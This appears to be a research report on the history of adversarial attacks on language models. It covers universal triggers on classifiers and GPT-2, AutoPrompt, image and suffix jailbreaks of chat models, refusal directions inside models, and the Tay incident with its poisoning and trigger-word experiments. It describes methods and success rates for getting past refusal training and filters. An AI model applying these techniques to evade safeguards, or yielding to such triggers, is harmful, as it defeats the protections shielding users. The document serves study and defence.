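The prediction can be wrong because it extends a straight line from the current token to one that may be far away. Wallace's team therefore used it only to make a shortlist. They took the best 20 to 100 candidates for a position, put each one into the trigger and measured the real loss, which greatly improved the results. They also used beam search, which keeps several of the best triggers as it moves from left to right, because the best token for one position may combine badly with later ones. Keeping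 five triggers made a substantial difference for reading comprehension but little for classification. For GPT-2 they kept one. The search then repeats with a new batch of texts.

### Triggers for classifiers and question answering

The team's first target was a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They barred the search from using words that express an opinion, since putting "awful" in front of a review would prove nothing. The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". With those three words in front, the model's accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. A different trigger cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more, with positive reviews dropping to 46% for one word and 13% for ten.

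The ban on opinion words matters when comparing this attack with later work. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the attack without the ban and added filters that favour natural phrases. They cut accuracy on positive reviews to 4%, but some of their triggers called the film garbage, so a classifier that changed its answer was arguably right. Training a model on such triggers raised its accuracy under attack from 12% to 48%.

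Wallace's team got their largest effect on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, a model classifies whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding a single word to the front of the second sentence reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%. The word "nobody" made one model label 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. A third model, which the team had not used to search for the words, lost as much accuracy on these pairs as the two they had used.

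Part of this fall in accuracy may not be a mistake, because a reader who finds "nobody" in front of "a man is outdoors" could reasonably take the result as a denial. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a similar search on a fact-checking model, in which 8 of the 18 best triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "neither". The attack became weaker when the trigger also had to preserve the claim's meaning. But negation can't account for the whole SNLI result, because the word "championship" also brought accuracy on entailment pairs below 1% in all three models.

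For SQuAD, the team chose an answer in advance for each type of question: a violent phrase for "why", a politician's name for "who", a date for "when" and a city for "where". They put the answer inside a string of words and added the string to the front of every paragraph. They counted an attack as successful only when the model returned the chosen answer exactly.

| Question type | Chosen answer alone | Full trigger | Same surrounding words, different answer | Full trigger on three other models |
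|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 31.6% | 44.5% | 14.2% to 49.7% |
| Who | 13.8% | 48.3% | 40.8% | 4.2% to 21.9% |
| When | 28.6% | 44.0% | 45.3% | 18.0% to 31.4% |
| Where | 16.9% | 46.7% | 49.2% | 5.9% to 9.4% |

For three of the four question types, the trigger's effect came mostly from the words around the answer, and an attacker could insert a new answer without another search. Transfer to other models was uneven. The 72% success rate on "why" questions in the paper's summary comes from one of those other models, after the team shortened the trigger by testing deletions on that model.

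### The trigger for GPT-2

GPT-2 generates text instead of choosing a label, so the team had to define the output they wanted differently. A fluent model adapts its continuation to the text before it, which makes it impossible to force one particular sentence after every input, so they targeted a kind of content instead. They wrote thirty racist statements, averaging about ten words each, and searched for a trigger that made those statements more probable.

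The researchers ran the search on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and allowed six tokens. The search produced a meaningless string of word fragments that ended with the name of a racial group. The team sampled 100 continuations of it and labelled them by hand, a process they describe as highly subjective. They judged 63% to be explicitly racist, and 98% to be either about race or offensive. When the prompt was only the group's name, 2% were explicitly racist. The same trigger produced explicit racism in 58% of samples from the 345-million-parameter version, whose text was also more fluent. GPT-2 still produced abuse when the team replaced the group's name with another group's.

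The evidence that this trigger is universal is weaker than the evidence for the classifier triggers. The team left user text out of the final version of the search because including it had made little difference. The 63% and 58% figures also come from prompts that contained only the trigger. The paper shows examples of racist text following the trigger and a harmless phrase from a user, but it does not report how often this happens.

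### Why the triggers worked

For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues could point to the training data. They calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

This measure is zero if a word turns up equally often under every label, and it rises as the word becomes more typical of one label. "Nobody" had the highest value of any word for contradiction. Most of the other triggers ranked near the top for the label they produced. The team then skipped the search and took words from the ranking. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to between 1.45% and 3.77%. Anyone with the dataset could have made these triggers by counting words, without access to a model.

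On SQuAD, strings built from the words most typically found near a type of answer did only slightly better than the chosen answer alone. Some words in the successful triggers are typical neighbours, as "because" is for "why" questions, but others never appear near answers of that type. Word order also mattered, since shuffling the trigger words cut the average success rate on "why" questions from 31.6% to 1.7%. When every question was reduced to its first word, such as "who?", the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where" and 96% of the time for "why". The models were largely matching the type of answer to the question word, and the triggers made the chosen answer look like a convincing match.

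Wallace's team had no comparable explanation for GPT-2. Subhash, Bialas and colleagues proposed a geometric one in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023). They suggest that the trigger, although meaningless to a reader, has an internal representation close to that of the racist statements used in the search, so the model continues the trigger as it would those statements.

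To test this, they ran ten groups of sentences through GPT-2, including versions of the trigger, the statements used in the search, other racist sentences, friendly sentences about racial groups and sentences about climate change. They averaged the numbers in the model's final layer to get one point for each sentence, then used UMAP to reduce the 768 dimensions to between 3 and 250. The trigger was close to both groups of racist sentences and further from the rest, including the friendly sentences about the same racial groups.

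The other triggers they tried fit the account less well. Triggers for anti-vaccine and flat-earth text lay near the text used to find them, but also near sentences that argued the opposite, and the model sometimes generated such sentences. For these subjects, the representation may capture the topic more than the opinion. Subhash's team also warns that reducing the dimensions could give an incomplete picture. The choice of layer is another problem, because GPT-2 computes its next-token probabilities from the final layer, so two inputs that lead to similar continuations should lie close together there anyway. The clustering may therefore reflect the trigger's effect more than it explains what causes that effect.

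In simpler experiments, the team tested how the trigger depended on its parts. Deleting words from the left made racist output less frequent. Only 6 of the 24 possible orders of the trigger's four words gave coherent racist text, and in five of those the group's name came last. When the team replaced the name with each of 100 random English words, only five produced offensive text. These tests cover one trigger, but they suggest that the meaningless words steered the tone while the last word supplied a subject. The original string also worked unchanged on OPT-350M, a model from Meta.

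Later work has not settled why machine-made prompts work, though it has found that they can be useful. According to *Unnatural language processing* (2023), a string of jumbled words got a model to name a place's continent more reliably than a sensible sentence did. The study also found that models process such strings differently from ordinary language at every stage. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) reports that gibberish prompts have some structure despite looking random.

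### Toxic text from ordinary prompts

GPT-2 could produce abuse without a special string. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half and had language models continue the first half 25 times. They scored the results with Perspective, an automated detector of toxic language. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic prompts and 88% of the toxic ones. GPT-3, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters, had almost the same rates, 50% and 87%. Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities. On a sample of 100 GPT-2 outputs, the researchers' own judgements agreed with it 80% of the time.

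These rates can't be compared directly with the trigger's, because they give the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 tries, while the trigger's are for single tries. If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a 48% chance over 25 tries would mean a chance of about 2.6% on each try. The trigger produced explicit racism on 63% of single tries, so it made an occasional failure common.

Gehman's team looked for the source in GPT-2's training data and scored 4.3% of the documents as toxic. At least 40,000 documents had appeared in a forum that Reddit later restricted, and 4,000 in one that it banned. A model that learns to predict such pages also learns to continue toxic text with more toxic text. *GLaM* (2021) reports that the toxicity of a much larger Google model's continuations also closely followed the toxicity of the prompt. Whatever the exact mechanism, we would expect a string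 that GPT-2 represents much as it represents racist text to make it produce more racist text.

### An attack with no refusal to overcome

OpenAI had kept links from some offensive forums out of GPT-2's training data, but GPT-2 was a base model, so the trigger did not have to overcome any refusal training.

The trigger also differed from an ordinary adversarial example, because it made GPT-2 produce unacceptable text without making it fail at its training task of predicting text: racist text may be a good prediction of what follows a racist-looking string. In that respect, the attack is closer to a jailbreak than the attacks on image classifiers were. It is also closer in method, since the search had to choose real tokens.

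Wei and colleagues propose two causes, but neither could operate fully in GPT-2 because both involve safety training, which GPT-2 lacked. One of them, mismatched generalization, has a rough parallel in Jia and Liang's retrained reading model. Retraining protected the model from misleading sentences at the end of a paragraph but hardly helped when the sentences and their fake answers changed. The model's tendency to match words, however, carried over to the new cases.

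Competing objectives require at least two objectives, and GPT-2 had only one, which was to predict text. Its tendency to continue a prompt in the prompt's own style, which is one side of the conflict, could already be measured. Gehman and colleagues came close to adding the other side when they trained GPT-2 further on web pages that the detector had scored as not toxic. With no prompt, the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 fell from 33% to 9%. With harmless prompts it fell from 48% to 23%, and with toxic prompts from 88% to 59%. The extra training changed the model's default behaviour proportionally more than its response to a hostile prompt, though counting any one result in 25 exaggerates the difference. The training made cleaner text more likely but did not teach the model to refuse. Even so, by 2020 researchers had a small base model in which further training had reduced an unwanted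 behaviour but the right prompt could still produce it.

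## From triggers on GPT-2 to attacks on models trained to refuse

Eric Wallace, the first author of the paper on GPT-2 triggers, also worked on *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi et al., 2020), which used the same kind of search to study what language models learn in their first stage of training. Researchers can test this by giving a model a sentence with a gap and looking at the words it predicts. But the predictions depend heavily on the wording, and a poor prompt can hide what the model has learned. *AutoPrompt* therefore used gradients to choose the wording. As with the triggers, it searched for one short string of tokens to add to every input, but it chose the string to make the correct answer more likely.

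AutoPrompt used an automated search to find prompts for BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in missing words. RoBERTa labelled 85.2% of film reviews correctly as positive or negative with a prompt written by a person, and 91.4% with one from the search. BERT improved from 63.2% to 82.3%. The best prompt for RoBERTa added the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" to each review. On a test of factual knowledge, prompts from the search got the right answer 43.3% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the best single prompt from earlier work.

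Shin and colleagues describe the result of any prompt as a lower bound on the knowledge a model contains, because a different prompt might elicit more. Similarly, a model that refuses a request may still be able to answer it. *AutoPrompt* had already adapted the trigger search to elicit correct answers from a model, though it had no refusals to overcome and nothing harmful to extract.

### Attacks that failed with text and worked with images

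In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether automated attacks could make chat models produce toxic words. They compared GPT-2 with LLaMA, a chat model without safety training, and Vicuna, a version of LLaMA further trained to prevent harmful output. They used two published search methods, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA is a more powerful relative of HotFlip and the trigger search.

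The attacker could change only the user's message. In earlier tests of ARCA, the attacker controlled the last tokens before the output, but here the chat program adds its own marker after the user's message to start the model's reply. The table gives success rates for attack text placed after the user's question.

| Model | Safety training | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 84% | 16% |
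| LLaMA | No | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 8% | 1% |

Vicuna's training seems to have protected it, but some of the failures must have had another cause. When the attack text came before the question, ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA, which had no safety training, and 6% on Vicuna.

Carlini and colleagues suspected that the attacks were too weak to reveal whether a model was robust. They tried huge numbers of inputs on GPT-2 until they found some that produced a particular unlikely word, then tested whether ARCA and GBDA could find any input with the same effect. Although a solution existed in every case, ARCA found one only 11.1% of the time and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, the rates rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. These tests show that the attacks were weak, but not that Vicuna was vulnerable, because they used harmless words and a model that had never learned to refuse.

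Attacks using images gave more direct evidence. Some chat models accept images, which they convert into numbers that enter the network alongside the token embeddings. An attacker can adjust the pixels gradually, as in the attacks on image classifiers. The team attacked several open models this way, including one trained with human feedback, and made them produce the chosen toxic text every time. One model refused to explain how to get away with murder, but gave advice when the request came with an altered image. The advice was poor, which the team attributed to the model's limited ability.

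The images showed that some inputs to the network could get past its safety training, but those inputs didn't have to match any sequence of real tokens. So Carlini and his co-authors could only conjecture that a better search would find text with the same effect.

### The suffix attack

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provided that search about a month later. Carlini and Milad Nasr were again co-authors, as was Matt Fredrikson. The team used gradients to shortlist token replacements and then measured their actual effect, as the trigger search and *AutoPrompt* had done. They still sought universal attacks that transfer between models. They describe their method as a simple extension of *AutoPrompt* and say that a seemingly minor change to the search had a surprisingly large effect.

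Zou and colleagues looked for a suffix that made the model begin by agreeing to the request, whereas the GPT-2 trigger had made particular statements more probable. A complete harmful answer would have been a less useful target, because a request can have many suitable answers and every request needs different ones. Compliant answers to different requests open in similar ways, and a model that has begun to comply usually continues. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already made use of this.

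The team compared their search with *AutoPrompt*'s in two tests. In one, the model had to produce an exact harmful sentence. In the other, a single suffix had to get the model to attempt 100 harmful requests that the search had not used.

| Test | Model | *AutoPrompt* search | New search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | Vicuna 7B | 25% | 88% |
| Exact sentence | Llama-2 7B Chat | 3% | 57% |
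| One suffix, new requests | Vicuna 7B | 98% | 98% |
| One suffix, new requests | Llama-2 7B Chat | 35% | 84% |

With the new target and the rest of the new set-up, the search from 2020 got past Vicuna's refusals as often as the new search did. The new search did much better only on Llama-2, a chat model from Meta, and on the harder task of making a model produce an exact sentence. An attacker in 2020 therefore already had most of the necessary search method, but chat models that refused requests were not yet widely available.

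The paper offers two possible reasons why nobody had made such an attack earlier. One is that researchers were used to attacking text classifiers, where the altered text is supposed to keep its meaning, so a string of nonsense proves little. The other is that extracting harmful behaviour perhaps became a reasonable goal only when models were powerful enough. The first explanation is incomplete. In 2018, He and Glass had already stopped requiring similarity to an ordinary input, and the GPT-2 trigger was itself nonsense. The second fits better, since asking a model for dangerous instructions is of little use if it can't write them.

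### The dispute over transfer

Having built suffixes on Vicuna and on Guanaco, another open model, Zou and colleagues tried them on commercial chatbots with 388 new requests.

| Model | Request alone | One suffix | At least one of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
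| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The last column counts a request as successful if any suffix in a group works, so it measures how often an attacker succeeds with several tries. The single-suffix column is a better test of universality. The scoring for PaLM 2, a Google model, was also lenient, because the team examined eight answers to each request and counted it as a success if any one was harmful.

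The high rate on GPT-3.5 may have arisen because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Attacks on image classifiers transfer especially well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. The team proposed making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to test this explanation.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, disputed how reliably suffixes transfer. They repeated the search several times and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. Developers had trained only six of these for safety using preferences between responses: two Gemma, two Llama-2 chat and two Starling models. For each model, they measured how much a suffix raised the rate of harmful answers compared with the request alone.

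Suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco did not, on average, raise the rate of harmful answers from Gemma 7B, Llama-2 7B or one of the Starling models. Some transferred to MPT-7B-Chat, which was not trained on preferences, but OpenChat-3.5, which also lacked that training, resisted them. Suffixes did not transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. Even when the researchers ran the search directly on the larger version, the rate of harmful answers rose by only 4 percentage points on average. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

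The title of that paper refers to what this report calls transfer between models. The attack did better on universality across requests. A suffix that worked on a model that had learned to refuse from examples usually worked on new requests too, including ones about subjects the search had not covered.

The two teams also got very different results when they attacked Llama-2 directly, and several differences in their tests could have contributed. Meade and colleagues used a more varied set of requests, because 25 of those in the original benchmark contained the word "bomb". They identified harmful answers with a trained classifier and stopped each search after 24 hours, by which time many searches on the preference-trained models had not found a working suffix. The team does not claim that no such suffixes exist, and this caution is necessary because weak attacks have often made image defences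 look secure. The results do show that the 2023 search was unreliable on these models, so that method cannot produce dependable transfer.

In another experiment, the team trained a Llama-2 base model to imitate the answers of the Llama-2 chat model. Without an attack, the copy gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests on average across five test sets, and the original gave none. Under attack, the copy was much easier to jailbreak. It had learned when to refuse ordinary requests but had not acquired the original's resistance to suffixes. Tests without suffixes would not have shown this difference.

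### What a suffix changes inside a model

Researchers have traced some of this weakness to the way models represent refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran harmful and harmless requests through each model, averaged the internal activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and an activation's strength along it acts as a refusal signal.

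The team changed the signal to test whether it caused refusals. Removing it made the models answer most harmful requests, with little effect on their general abilities. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, one altered model replied that the information could be dangerous.

The team then examined a suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of the models. They ran each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the working suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal signal was strong for the requests alone and with the random suffix, but the working suffix reduced it to about the level of a harmless request.

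The team looked for the cause in the model's attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal signal normally drew on the harmful request, but when the working suffix was present, they drew more on the suffix and less on the request. The team studied one suffix on one small model, so other suffixes may work differently.

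*Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* adds indirect support. It reports that an attack designed to weaken the refusal signal transferred to GPT-4o 76% of the time.

A single direction now looks like too simple a description of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each. The safety refusals are more like one another than like refusals due to a model's limited abilities. But strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. According to *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal.

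The same review describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a model's signal for harmfulness from its signal for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, a model still represents the request as harmful but does not refuse it. This distinction may reconcile two earlier findings. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppressed their refusal signal, while a previous study found that suffixes left a model's representation of harmfulness almost unchanged. The two studies may have measured different signals.

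On the geometric explanation, the GPT-2 trigger worked because the model represented it similarly to racist text. The suffix on Qwen worked by weakening a response learned in safety training, which GPT-2 did not have. Similar search methods can therefore exploit different weaknesses, depending on the model's training.

### Whether the differences break the lineage

Wei and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from most earlier attacks because jailbreaks elicit unsafe capabilities instead of causing errors, and because people can usually read them. The first difference clearly separates jailbreaks from attacks on image classifiers, but less clearly from the text attacks that came in between. Racist text from GPT-2 was not necessarily a prediction error, and *AutoPrompt* searched for prompts that produce correct answers, using a method that works the same way whether the target output is right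 or wrong.

The distinction matters more for how much harm an attack can do. A successful attack on a weak model may give the attacker nothing useful, as the bad advice about murder shows. The same attack becomes more dangerous when the model can give better information, even if the method and the refusal are unchanged.

Hand-written jailbreaks are readable, unlike most machine-made suffixes. However, Zou and colleagues noticed that part of one suffix resembled a garbled instruction to begin the answer the way the search was meant to make it begin, although the search had no rule favouring readable text. They contrast this with adversarial changes to images, which usually have no meaning to a person.

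Rando and colleagues instead emphasize that researchers can no longer easily tell whether an attack has succeeded. To judge an attack on a classifier, researchers compare the classifier's label with the correct one. Early jailbreak studies looked for phrases typical of refusals, but a model can avoid those phrases and still give nothing harmful. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, Vicuna produced the target insult and then said it was joking, which counted as a success under their rule.

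Researchers now often ask another language model to judge the answers. Some of these judges treat anything other than a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool them. A defence can also get a misleadingly high score if it filters answers with a model similar to the judge. Human judges are imperfect too, since a non-expert can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Even with an accurate judge, researchers still have to decide what should count as an attack. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage may produce harmful text, but it reveals no important weakness.

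Zou and colleagues argue that the lack of limits on the input is also an advantage, because it makes the problem clearer than in attacks on text classifiers. Researchers attacking a classifier must decide whether a change to the text has altered the correct answer, whereas no prompt should make a chatbot produce harmful content. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this argument but reply that a forbidden answer can take many forms and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it hard to check that a model never produces harmful content.

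Success was already hard to measure when Wallace's team labelled GPT-2's output by hand. The difficulty arose when researchers moved from models that choose labels to models that write text, so it doesn't distinguish the GPT-2 trigger from a jailbreak suffix. Of the differences considered here, only the target model's training to refuse clearly distinguishes them. The methods developed continuously from the 2019 triggers to the 2023 suffixes.

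### Resistance in newer models

In the 2023 tests, newer commercial models usually resisted suffixes better than older ones. GPT-4 failed less often than GPT-3.5, and Claude 2 almost never complied. Zou and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, since Vicuna's connection with ChatGPT may have helped the attack on GPT-3.5, and the Claude website seemed to screen messages before they reached the model. In one case, they got Claude 2 to comply by playing a simple word game with it before making the request.

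In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they distinguish between average resistance, which depends on how often typical attacks succeed, and worst-case resistance, which depends on whether any attack does. They think worst-case resistance has barely improved, because most models can still produce harmful output under attack. The paper appeared at a 2026 conference, but the evidence it cites dates from 2025 or earlier, so it can't settle how well the newest models perform.

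Developers increasingly add other safeguards around a model, such as filters on its input and output. Rando's team agrees that these layers have protected users from harmful content. The layers also make the system harder for outsiders to study, because a company can change any of them without announcing it and a researcher may not know which one stopped an attack. Other detectors look for harmful directions inside the model, but the precedent from image research is discouraging, since similar detectors there worked only until attackers designed new attacks against them.

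## How users made Microsoft's Tay post abuse

Tay's attackers used only Twitter accounts, without gradients or a search program. Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit launched Tay on 23 March 2016, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. The chatbot was meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and wrote like a 19-year-old woman. Within hours, a post on the message board 4chan linked to the account and urged people to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages, according to O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*. Tay was soon praising Hitler. Microsoft deleted the worst posts, but more followed, and it suspended the account within about 16 hours, after Tay had posted more than 96,000 times.

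Microsoft had prepared for abuse. In *Learning from Tay's introduction*, Microsoft's apology of 25 March 2016, vice president Peter Lee wrote that the team had built in "a lot of filtering", run studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested the bot. Ars Technica reported that Tay gave safe, prepared answers on some subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police in 2014. Microsoft also ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which about 40 million people used. Lee blamed Tay's failure on a coordinated attack by a small group of users who had exploited a vulnerability the team had overlooked, but he did not say what the vulnerability was.

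On 30 March Microsoft put Tay back online by accident while testing it. Tay posted about smoking cannabis, then got stuck in a loop, telling users several times a second that they were too fast and should rest. These messages reached more than 200,000 followers before Microsoft took Tay down again. The company released a successor, Zo, in December.

### Repetition on request

The simplest way to make Tay post abuse was to write "repeat after me" followed by the text, which Tay would then post. *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a case study from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, describes this as a capability that made Tay particularly easy to manipulate. The Guardian reported at the time, in a passage O'Reilly quotes, that users had encouraged Tay to repeat slogans about Hitler and the September 11 attacks.

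The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) says that Microsoft traced the abuse to this command, but Lee's apology does not mention it. Microsoft came closest to confirming it in an emailed statement, which Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) quote in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. In the statement, Microsoft accuses users of abusing Tay's "commenting skills", which could mean repetition or its replies in general.

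Accounts also differ on where the behaviour came from. O'Reilly's chapter describes a feature embedded in Tay's programming, but outsiders do not know whether Microsoft's programmers wrote the command or Tay learned it from conversations. If programmers wrote it, ordinary software may have copied the text without the language model choosing any of the words. Microsoft could then have fixed the fault by deleting the feature or running its filters on the copied text. A learned behaviour would be a more interesting precedent for jailbreaks, because the model would have learned to follow a user's instruction regardless of its content.

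### Abuse that nobody dictated

Some of Tay's abusive posts did not repeat a user's words. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. In another exchange, someone asked Tay to summarize an encyclopedia entry. A reporter for MIT Technology Review joined in and remarked that Tay had already failed to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's. Tay answered them both with a comment about Swift and rape.

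The usual explanation is that Tay learned from its abusers. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, and Lee wrote that the company had expected the system to improve by talking to more people. So Microsoft meant Tay to learn, but it did not say how or how fast. It also promised a more personalized experience on the website, which a program can provide by storing facts about a user without changing any weights.

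*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) describes one way a chatbot can learn from its users. The developer collects recent conversations, trains the model on them, releases the updated model and repeats the process. If Tay worked this way, that day's abuse could have changed its weights only through a round of training completed within the 16 hours Tay was online, and no public account reports one.

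The unprompted abuse could have had other sources. Tay could already hold a conversation when it launched, and the text used to give it that ability may have contained abuse, as GPT-2's training data did. A hostile conversation could also have led to hostile replies without Tay learning anything new, because a chatbot's reply depends on the last few messages as well as on its weights.

People outside Microsoft can't reliably tell from Tay's posts what it had learned, because staff may have written some and users may have dictated others. On 24 March, Tay told one user that it now loved feminism, though it had also called feminism a disease. The Washington Post suspected that Microsoft's staff had begun editing the replies, because Tay gave nearly identical answers to different people who mentioned Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry.

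### Data poisoning or obedience

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, files the case under data poisoning and calls it "Tay Poisoning". According to a copy of the entry on PromptRiskDB, users coordinated to exploit a feedback loop. They used the repeat command to skew the dataset Tay learned from towards offensive language, and Tay then produced such language unprompted in conversations with innocent users.

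It is not obvious how the first step would lead to the second. In the design that Weeks and colleagues describe, developers train the chatbot only on what users write, because training it on its own replies would reinforce its mistakes. Tay's repetition of the abuse would therefore not enter the training data. The user's message would, but an ordinary insult would have had the same effect without a command to repeat it. Microsoft may have built Tay differently. The command also fits the standard definition of poisoning poorly. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* describes attackers who alter a dataset or its labels to plant a weakness they can use later, whereas someone who told Tay to repeat a slogan got the result at once.

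The other reading is that users exploited the fact that Tay followed commands, and a fresh copy of Tay would have followed them too. A jailbreak also works without changing the model's weights. Poisoning, by contrast, changes the model for everyone, including people who ask for nothing offensive. Tay can therefore be a precursor of jailbreaks only to the extent that users relied on its following commands.

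The evidence that Tay repeated users' words on command is stronger than the evidence that it learned from them, since several accounts describe the command and what it did. But repetition is a very weak form of jailbreak, because the user supplied all of the harmful content and extracted no knowledge or skill from Tay. The attack was damaging because the text appeared in public under a Microsoft account.

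There is also no evidence that Tay had any safety training. Its known restrictions were filters and prepared answers, so the attack would be closer to NIST's broad definition of a jailbreak, which is not limited to trained refusals, than to the narrower one. Still, the attack loosely resembles competing objectives, because Tay's tendency to do what users asked overrode the restrictions on what it could post.

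### Tests of the poisoning route

Weeks and colleagues call Tay a real case of the attack they studied, though they admit that the incident gave little technical information. When Cheruvu, Weeks and colleagues (2023) presented the work at ACSAC, a computer security conference, their slides cited two newspaper stories for the claim that the incident resulted from learning through dialogue. Their experiments show what poisoning can do to a chatbot of this kind but provide little evidence about whether it happened to Tay.

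The team attacked two chatbots. One was BART, a 140-million-parameter language model that the team trained on 13,118 everyday conversations. The other was a 400-million-parameter version of Facebook's BlenderBot, which its developers had trained on conversations chosen to show traits such as empathy and knowledge. Other chatbots played the users, because hiring people would have been expensive and raised ethical problems. The team generated 24,000 ten-turn conversations for each target, then retrained the target on samples of what the users said.

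In some of the conversations, a hostile program posed as a user and wrote something abusive on each of its turns. The team tried three sources of abuse, and the most effective was usually a chatbot they had trained on toxic Reddit comments. Its insults suited the conversation, which probably made them easier to learn from than insults picked at random from a dataset. After retraining the targets, the team sent each one 1,000 harmless and 1,000 abusive inputs and used an automated classifier to count the toxic replies. The table gives averages over five runs with the Reddit-trained attacker.

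| Conversations poisoned | BART, harmless input | BART, abusive input | BlenderBot, harmless input | BlenderBot, abusive input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.64% | 0.04% | 0.58% |
| 1% | 0.12% | 9.58% | 0.20% | 4.64% |
| 10% | 3.42% | 37.80% | 2.66% | 24.38% |
| 30% | 21.98% | 60.52% | 7.60% | 40.06% |

These figures are probably too low, because the team tuned the classifier to avoid false alarms and it missed about a third of toxic text in tests.

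Poisoning had a much larger effect on replies to abusive input. With 1% of conversations poisoned (240 of 24,000), BART gave toxic replies to almost a tenth of abusive messages but to hardly any harmless ones. A small campaign against a similar chatbot would mostly affect its replies to people who were already abusive. But Tay posted so often that even if only 0.12% of its posts had been toxic, there would have been about 115 of them, enough to account for the examples reporters found. Those examples are therefore as consistent with light poisoning as with the explanations that involve no learning.

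A chatbot's earlier training gave it some protection. The attacker trained on highly toxic Reddit comments gave toxic replies to harmless messages only 40% of the time, so the team had to generate extra replies and select the most toxic. They suspect this was because BART's original training text was mostly clean. BlenderBot resisted poisoning better than BART did, which they attribute to the carefully chosen conversations it was trained on.

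In a second attack, the team tried to make the chatbots abusive only when a message contained a particular word. The hostile program sent a harmless message containing the word, waited for the reply, and then sent an insult. With 10% of conversations poisoned, BART gave a toxic reply to 74.82% of harmless inputs containing the word and 1.30% of other harmless inputs. BlenderBot did so for only 6.48% of inputs with the word, but the rate rose to 70.58% when the attacker used more repetitive insults. Such a word works like the GPT-2 trigger, except that the attackers first had to train the model to associate it with abuse. Nobody has reported a planted trigger in Tay.

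The obvious defence is to remove toxic messages before retraining. With 30% of conversations poisoned, BART gave toxic replies to 60.52% of abusive messages, and a filter cut this to 5.86%. The attackers then replaced words in the insults with synonyms until a different classifier, which they could query freely, no longer flagged them. Enough of the reworded insults got past the defender's filter to raise the rate to 36.72%. Filtering the chatbot's replies as well as the training data lowered it to 18.24%. Biggio's team had used a substitute classifier in the same way against PDF detectors.

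Some harmful replies contain no abuse themselves but agree with an abusive remark. *Optimus* (2025), which tests a defence on three more chatbots, includes such replies in its training examples.

### Separating trolls from other users

Weeks and colleagues looked at conversations without considering who wrote them. A company that runs a public chatbot can also compare messages from the same account, and people who abuse a chatbot once often do it again. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2022) tested whether this helps, using data from the public release of BlenderBot 3, a later version of the chatbot. Crowdworkers judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate.

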